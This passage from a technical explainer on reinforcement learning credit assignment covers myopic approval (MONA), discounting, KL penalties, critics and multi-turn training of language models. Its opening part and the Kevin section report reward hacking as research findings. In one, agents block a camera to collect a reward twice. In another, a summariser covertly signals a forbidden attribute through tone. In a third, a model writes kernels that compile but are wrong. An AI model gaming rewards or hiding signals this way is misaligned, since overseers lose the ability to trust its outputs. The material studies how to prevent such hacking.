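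In the two-step example, an ideal overseer would give walk an approval of 0.9 × V*(M) = 2.7 and bait an approval of 0. The signals are then 2.7 and 1, and the myopic update is 0.25 × 1.7 = +0.425, the same as with optimal advantages. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ideal approval always leads to an optimal policy, and that if approval reflects the prospects of some expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Even an imperfect overseer who would go forward in M only half the time gives walk an approval of 1.35, which exceeds bait's signal of 1. If the overseer would do so only a fifth of the time, the approval falls to 0.54 and the agent takes the bait.

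Their Camera Dropbox experiment is about the size of a toy RLHF problem. An agent on a four-by-four grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole, so the designers expect one box per episode. But there are two boxes, and the agent can block the camera with one, then push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. The approval came from the values of a policy that does the job as intended.

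Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for PPO:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, with later rewards | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| one step at a time, with approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The approval was nearly ideal here, so the result shows what the method can do with a very good overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, one-step agents performed the intended behaviour less consistently. Agents that also looked a few steps ahead could recover much of the performance without hacking, but those that looked too far ahead learned to block the camera. In another test, one-step training started from a policy that always blocked the camera and removed that habit, so the method can correct this hack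 as well as prevent it.

It is crucial to restrict what the approval can depend on. If the overseer waits to see how the episode turns out and then approves each action by the rewards that followed, the signal is r_t plus the discounted later rewards, which is the return, so the agent has the same incentives as under ordinary REINFORCE. Farquhar and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a task where a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summary alone. They built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, although the agent was supposed to ignore it. When the approval for a summary was based on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone.

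The method also doesn't stop the agent from exploiting reward model errors within a single step. Suppose again that the reward model predicts 0.4 for waiting in M, where the true reward is 0. An ideal overseer gives waiting an approval of 2.7, since the agent can still go forward afterwards. The total for waiting is then 3.1, compared with 3 for going forward, so the agent waits and faces the same choice on the next step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs other safeguards against single-step hacks, and they don't recommend it for current systems, where they consider monitoring and correction sufficient.

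Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned one, which brings the method closer to RLHF. Two simple classifiers used the time step, state and action to estimate the probability that the agent would behave as intended and the probability that it would hack. The approval was the difference between these two probabilities. The best run with a calibrated classifier showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

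That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that has learned so little would rarely block a camera, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The experiment does show that good approval is hard to obtain, even on a grid of 16 squares.

### Testing which signal a model has learned

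In a toy problem, one can check what kind of signal the model has learned from the labels before choosing γ. The most direct way is to compare its outputs for two actions in a state where the action with the better immediate result has the worse future. A model that has learned rewards scores bait at 1 and walk at 0, while one that has learned optimal advantages scores bait at −1.7 and walk at 0.

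If the model's outputs are too noisy to trust, you can ask the labellers the same question. Twenty comparisons of a single bait step with a single walk step should normally settle it. People who judge by reward would choose bait about 15 times, and people who judge by regret about 3 times. The labellers need to know what M offers, because otherwise they can only judge the reward, even if they want to judge the decision.

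When there are few states and actions, listing every output also helps. For optimal advantages, the highest output is the same in every state, whereas for the true rewards it is 1 in S and 3 in M. For advantages over the current policy, the average output, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is the same in every state. These shared values need not be 0, because the model may have added a constant to every output. CartPole's built-in reward passes both checks without being an advantage, because it is 1 everywhere, so the outputs must also differ between the actions in a state. A model whose only input is the pole's angle before the push gives every action in a state the same output, so it can't have learned an advantage.

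The last test is to freeze the model, train a myopic agent (γ = 0) and a second agent (γ = 0.9) on it, and score whole episodes with a measure that doesn't use the model. On true rewards, the myopic two-step agent ends up near 1 and the γ = 0.9 agent near 2.7. On exact optimal advantages, both approach 2.7. If the myopic agent does clearly better, the signal is probably an advantage with errors that build up in the return, and any loop where the outputs add up to more than 0 is worth checking. If both do well, the choice depends on which fault is more likely later. Returns are more robust to outdated advantages, while the myopic update is more robust to a wrong constant.

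## Language models with one reward at the end

In RLHF for language models, the reward model usually outputs one score for each finished response. The policy is the language model. Its actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The environment only appends each new token to the text. The episode ends when the model picks a token that marks the end of the response, and only that last token has a reward.

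The two-step example already fits this pattern. Bait becomes a short answer that ends at once and scores 1. Walk becomes a first word that leads to one of two longer answers, which score 3 and 0. The reward for walk is 0 because the reward model doesn't score unfinished text.

### What each token receives

Number the tokens of a response from 0 to T − 1 and call its score R. Every reward before the last token is zero, so the return has only one term:

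G_t = γ^(T−1−t) R

With γ = 0, this is zero for every token except the last. If the last token is always the same end marker, the myopic update can teach the model when to stop but not what to write. At an unfinished response s, its expected value is

R(s) ∇π(end|s)

where R(s) is the score the response would get if it ended there. If that score is positive, the update makes stopping more likely, even when a much better answer was a few words away. If the score is negative, the update makes stopping less likely, however bad the rest would be. Subtracting the average score from the last token's reward doesn't help, because the model then learns to stop wherever the text so far would score above average.

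With γ = 1, every token has the same return, R. With γ = 0.99, the last of 500 tokens has a return of R, a token 100 places earlier has 37% of R, and the first token has about 0.7% of R.

Discounting also changes which response is best. At γ = 0.99, a 100-token response with a score of 1 has a return of 0.37, measured from the prompt. A 500-token response would need a score of about 56 for the same return. This is why γ = 1 is common in language model training, according to *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025).

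Setting γ = 1 also makes an arbitrary constant c in the reward model's output harmless. With one score per response, the constant adds c to the return whatever the response's length, so it acts as a baseline. With discounting, it would instead add cγ^(T−1) to the return from the prompt, which depends on the length T. If all the scores were negative, the model could then improve its return by writing longer responses. With γ = 0.99, for example, a score of −1 after 500 tokens counts as only −0.007 at the start.

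### The whole response as one action

The probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and with γ = 1 the update for one response is

R Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t|s_t) = R ∇ log π(y|x)

The left side treats each token as an action and weights it by its return, while the right side treats the whole response as a single action and weights it by its immediate reward. Both give the same update, so for whole responses it makes no difference whether we use the immediate reward or the return.

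Williams's episodic version of REINFORCE has the same form. The equality may also explain some mistakes in toy implementations. A programmer who has seen the loss −R log π(y|x) in language model code might reuse it in CartPole, replacing R with each step's predicted reward. But log π(y|x) covers the whole episode, while the log-probability at a CartPole step covers only one push.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that treating tokens as separate actions is unnecessary when only full responses have scores. Separate actions do, however, allow a different baseline for each token, since the expected score V(s_t) changes as the response grows. A method that treats the whole response as one action has a single baseline for each prompt.

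In the two-step example with γ = 1, V(S) is 1.25 and V(M) is 1.5. The variance of the estimate for θ_M is 0.422 with no baseline, 0.148 with 1.25 as the baseline for both tokens, and 0.141 with 1.5 as the baseline in M. So the single baseline achieves nearly all of the reduction here, but it could do much worse in a long proof. If a mistake in the third line makes success impossible, V falls to zero at that point. Every later token then gets a weight of zero with an exact critic, but the same negative weight with a single baseline.

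### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

RLHF for language models usually adds a second reward, which is not zero before the end. It penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, usually the model from which training started. Without it, according to Ahmadian and colleagues, optimizing the reward model's score makes the text less coherent. The penalty on each token is

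−β log [π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)]

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own choices is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so people call this the KL penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues used β = 0.03 for summaries and generally 0.10 for dialogue.

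Suppose a three-token response has a score of 2, with β = 0.1 and γ = 1. Training has doubled the probability of the first token, left the second unchanged and made the third eight times as likely.

| Token | Probability in the reference model | Probability now | Penalty | Myopic weight | Return | Whole-response weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
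| second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.79 | 1.72 |
| third | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.21 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.72 |

The returns now differ between tokens because the returns for the second and third tokens exclude the first token's penalty. The whole-response weight includes that penalty for every token. This doesn't change the gradient on average, for the same reason that earlier rewards drop out of the policy gradient. In this example, each token's return is within 4% of the whole-response weight.

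With myopic weights, every token before the last is weighted only by its own penalty, which is negative whenever training has made the token more likely. The expected update for each of these earlier tokens is −β times the gradient of the KL divergence at that point in the text, which pulls the model back toward the reference model. No score counteracts this pull until the last token.

Discounting has a similar effect in long responses. If the first of 500 tokens has a penalty of −0.07 and the response scores 2, the score contributes only 0.013 to that token's return at γ = 0.99. Even if no later token has a penalty, the return is negative, so the update makes the first token of a good answer less likely.

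The derivation of REINFORCE assumed that rewards don't depend on the policy's parameters θ, but the penalty, unlike the score, does. This dependence adds a term to the gradient equal to −β times the mean score function, which is zero. A program can therefore treat the penalty as a constant, like any other reward.

The penalties also add up over a response. With β = 0.1 and an average log ratio of 0.02 per token, a 500-token response loses 1 point and a 5,000-token response loses 10. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the longer response totals −9 even when it is correct. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that this could keep a model from learning to reason at length. Its training used γ = 1, so discounting wasn't the cause. Adding a reward for length consistently led to longer responses and better reasoning behaviour.

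### Comparing the two views in 2024

Ahmadian and colleagues compared REINFORCE on whole responses with methods that treat each token as an action. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on dialogue. Both models are small and old by current standards. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference text, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

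| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole response, leave-one-out baseline, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| whole response, leave-one-out baseline, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| whole response, running-mean baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| token by token, returns minus a learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

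The third and fourth rows come closest to a direct comparison of the two views. The two methods' results are almost equal on summaries, as expected from the algebra, and the whole-response method is slightly ahead on dialogue. The methods also use different baselines, so the small gaps may come from the baselines rather than from how each method defines an action.

PPO does worse in every column. Unlike the other methods, it can replace part of the observed return with the critic's predictions, depending on λ. That didn't help in the λ test described earlier, where the reward fell steadily as λ went from 1 to 0. The researchers attributed this to pretrained models concentrating their probability on a few tokens. After the first token of a response, the Llama model they examined put about 60% of the probability at each step on the most likely token and over 90% on the top 16.

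The large gap on Llama dialogue should be interpreted with some caution. PPO's responses there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for the best method, and GPT-4 judged the responses on helpfulness. PPO may have converged on very short answers for reasons unrelated to its treatment of tokens. The researchers also tried two learning rates for PPO and three for the leave-one-out method, and they didn't check GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

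### Better critics for long reasoning

Many later methods for training reasoning models, including GRPO, also give every token in a response the same weight. Their reward often comes from a program that checks the final answer instead of from a learned score, but it still comes only at the end.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on mathematics problems, using training responses of up to 8,192 tokens, far longer than those in the 2024 tests. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 35.4% for GRPO, 34.6% for ordinary PPO and 35.6% for SPPO, a version of PPO that treats the whole response as one action. With an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 38.5%, ordinary PPO 37.5% and SPPO 38.0%. So even with these longer responses, an ordinary critic that values every token brought no clear benefit.

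The same experiments suggest that the problem lies in the critic. With γ = λ = 1, the weight on a token is R − V(s_t), so the weights on neighbouring tokens differ only by the change in V. In one response, the model correctly wrote that sin² x = 0 and then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. Wang and colleagues estimated the true values by letting the model finish the response many times from each point. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 across the wrong claim, while PPO's critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Over many such pairs of points, the critic did no better than chance at predicting the direction of the change, getting it right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end.

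Their replacement uses Bayes' rule. If the reward is 0 or 1, V(s_t) is the probability that the response will succeed. A new token changes the odds of success by the ratio

P(token | the response succeeds) / P(token | the response fails)

where both probabilities also depend on the text so far. Suppose the odds are even and the next token is twice as likely in successful responses as in failed ones. The odds become 2 to 1, so V rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A second token of the same kind makes the odds 4 to 1 and V becomes 0.8. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions. The new critic therefore outputs one number for each token, adds the numbers up and applies a sigmoid to the sum. It trains only on the final outcomes, like the old one.

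With this critic, average accuracy was 41.6% for the smaller model, 7.0 points above ordinary PPO, and 45.9% for the larger one, 8.4 points above. This qualifies the 2024 conclusion, because modelling unfinished responses can be worthwhile, but only if the critic is good enough.

The reason the new critic works so well is less clear. In a test with a fixed policy, it got the direction of the change in value right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss function. That seems a small improvement for such a large gain in accuracy. During training, the signs of its token weights matched the estimated true signs 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. Some of this may come from the sigmoid alone. The sigmoid keeps V between 0 and 1, so R − V can't be negative when R is 1, but an ordinary critic can output a value above 1 and get the sign wrong.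 A standard critic with a sigmoid and the same loss did better than PPO but worse than the new critic.

The critic's quality also affects the choice of λ. If a critic outputs the same value for every state and γ = 1, the weight on a token is R minus that value, multiplied by λ once for each later token. With λ = 0.95, the first token of a 50-token response has 8% of the last token's weight. The first token of a 500-token response has less than a hundred-billionth of the last token's weight. A λ slightly below 1 is therefore harmless only if the critic carries information about the outcome back to the early tokens.

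*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) proposes separate λ values for the policy and the critic. Because training is expensive, it recommends a smaller λ for the policy to speed up convergence. It also pretrains the critic. Wang and colleagues tried policy λ values of 1, 0.95 and 0 (the last for segments of text instead of single tokens), and their critic still outperformed PPO's in every case. The finding that λ = 1 is best therefore seems to depend on the critic and the task.

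### Discounting to get shorter answers

Long responses take time and money, and training with γ = 1 gives no incentive for brevity. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that standard RLHF hasn't used discounting but that reasoning may need it. It adds that advanced reasoning models can write long answers even to "What is 2+3?", and that RLHF can exploit a reward model's slight bias toward long answers.

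*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. This makes long correct answers worth less than short ones, but all tokens within a response have the same weight, whether early or late.

The full policy gradient does the same. With the outer factor γ^t, the weight is

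γ^t × γ^(T−1−t) R = γ^(T−1) R

for every token. With the outer factor and γ = 0.99, each token of a 500-token response has a weight of 0.7% of R. Without it, only the first token's weight is that small, and the update mostly trains the end of the response.

If γ is close enough to 1, discounting need not reduce accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, the policy with the highest discounted return then has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful responses on average. But γ may have to be very close to 1. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time with 200-token answers and another succeeds 78% of the time with 100-token answers. The first has the higher discounted return only if γ is above 0.99975. With γ = 0.99, the first policy's return is 0.11 and the second's is 0.29, so training would favour the less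 accurate policy.

The experiments used GRPO with and without the discount.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 218 | 91.1% | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 491 | 64.6% | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 1,134 | 61.0% | 716 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 1,060 | 35.7% | 708 |

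For each model, the researchers tried several discount factors and kept the one that produced the shortest responses while matching the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. The table therefore shows only that some discount was harmless for these tasks. In a separate test on a smaller model, stronger discounting kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy. Discounting the final answer as well as the reasoning also lowered accuracy slightly, because the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

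Another way to get short answers is to subtract a small penalty for every token. Ayoub and colleagues treat this as equivalent to discounting when γ is close to 1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers penalties riskier, because the model may stop early to avoid them instead of solving the problem.

A hard problem shows how both could be right. Suppose the model succeeds 30% of the time after 500 tokens of reasoning, and each token carries a penalty of 0.001. Its expected return is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so giving up at once is better. With a discount instead of a penalty, failures are worth 0 at any length, so trying is always worth more than giving up. The two methods behave alike only when the total penalty is small compared with the chance of success. But discounting dilutes the return and gives distant rewards less influence, a drawback that *Concise Reasoning via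 Reinforcement Learning* also mentions.

The best γ can differ between rewards in the same response. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward for correct answers and a penalty for repetition, each with its own discount factor. The penalty worked best with a low γ, which concentrates the penalty on the tokens that caused it. The correctness reward needed a higher γ, because with a lower one the model quickly abandoned approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. As with θ_M in the two-step example, the repetition penalty is close to its cause, so a short horizon loses little.

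### Conversations and tools

A turn is everything the model writes before something outside it responds. It might be a reply that a user answers, or a search query or program whose result is returned as new text. All the tokens within a turn can share one weight, but the turns are steps in an episode, so we again have to choose between weighting each turn by its immediate reward and weighting it by its return.

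The two-step example also applies to a conversation in which a user asks a vague question. Guessing what they meant scores 1 and ends the conversation. Asking a clarifying question scores 0 but allows a reply that scores 3. Training each reply only on its own score teaches the model to guess, unless the raters already considered what each reply would lead to.

User messages and tool outputs come from the environment, so a program must exclude their tokens from the sum of score functions, even though they appear in the same text as the model's tokens.

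In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. In each turn, the model writes a kernel, and the system compiles it, tests it and measures its speed. The model then sees the results and revises the kernel. An incorrect kernel scores 0. A correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup, which is the running time of a standard PyTorch version divided by the kernel's running time.

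Since every turn has a score, there are several ways to reward it. Suppose the first kernel fails, the second is correct but runs at half the standard speed, and the third is correct and 1.2 times as fast as the standard version. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.5.

| Reward for a turn | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own score | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| the best score in the episode | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
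| discounted sum of scores from that turn on, γ = 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| highest discounted score from that turn on, γ = 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Baronio and colleagues first tried the two simplest rewards. The first used each turn's own score, which is the myopic update, and it failed to reward early, imperfect kernels that led to fast ones later. The second gave every turn the best score, which ignored what each turn had contributed and needed more samples. They describe both problems but don't report scores.

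They then compared discounted sums and discounted maximums, each with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8. The sum with γ = 0.4 did best over eight turns, although it was behind in the first turn. The maximum with γ = 0.8 did better when there were fewer turns.

A discount factor of 0.4 gives an effective horizon of only 1.7 turns. Losing 0.4 points on one turn is worthwhile only if it raises the next turn's score by more than 1 point. This discount factor is much more myopic than the values of 0.99 and above in the robot and Atari experiments. It can work partly because each turn is a large step, with thousands of tokens of reasoning and a complete program. It may also help that a later kernel's speed depends mostly on the turn that produced it.

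The researchers trained the final model from QwQ-32B, with the discounted sum as the reward and four turns per episode. For comparison, they also trained QwQ-32B on single attempts, with each kernel's own score as the reward. They tested both models on 100 new tasks, with 128 kernels per task. The table gives the speedup of the best kernel for each task, averaged over all tasks, counting a task as 0 if no kernel was correct.

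| Training | 16 episodes of 8 turns | 128 single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| several turns, discounted sum | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| single attempts, own score | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| none (QwQ-32B) | 0.53 | 0.42 |

With eight turns, both trained models solved 82% of the tasks but differed in the speed of their kernels. With single attempts, the model trained on single attempts wrote slightly faster kernels. This fits the idea that training on returns teaches a model to write kernels it can improve later. But the comparison changes two things, because the single-attempt model had also never practised using test results from an earlier turn. Isolating the effect of the return would require training both models over several turns and changing only the reward. For that comparison, the paper reports only that using each turn's own score failed, without giving figures.

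Rewarding intermediate steps directly didn't work either. When the researchers rewarded kernels just for compiling or running, the model optimized for that and often wrote kernels that compiled but were wrong. Weighting future turns more heavily can't fix this, because the return also includes the extra reward.

Training eventually became unstable, and the model began writing repetitive nonsense, first in the last turn and then in earlier ones. The baseline may have contributed, because the program standardises each task's returns across all turns, although later turns have fewer future scores to add. If every kernel in a four-turn episode scored 1, the returns would be 1.62, 1.56, 1.4 and 1, with a mean of about 1.4. Before scaling, the last turn would have a weight of −0.4 and the first +0.23, even though the kernels were equally good. A separate mean for each turn would remove this difference.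 Baronio and colleagues instead limited the gradient's size and changed how the loss accounts for length, which delayed the nonsense until about step 100.
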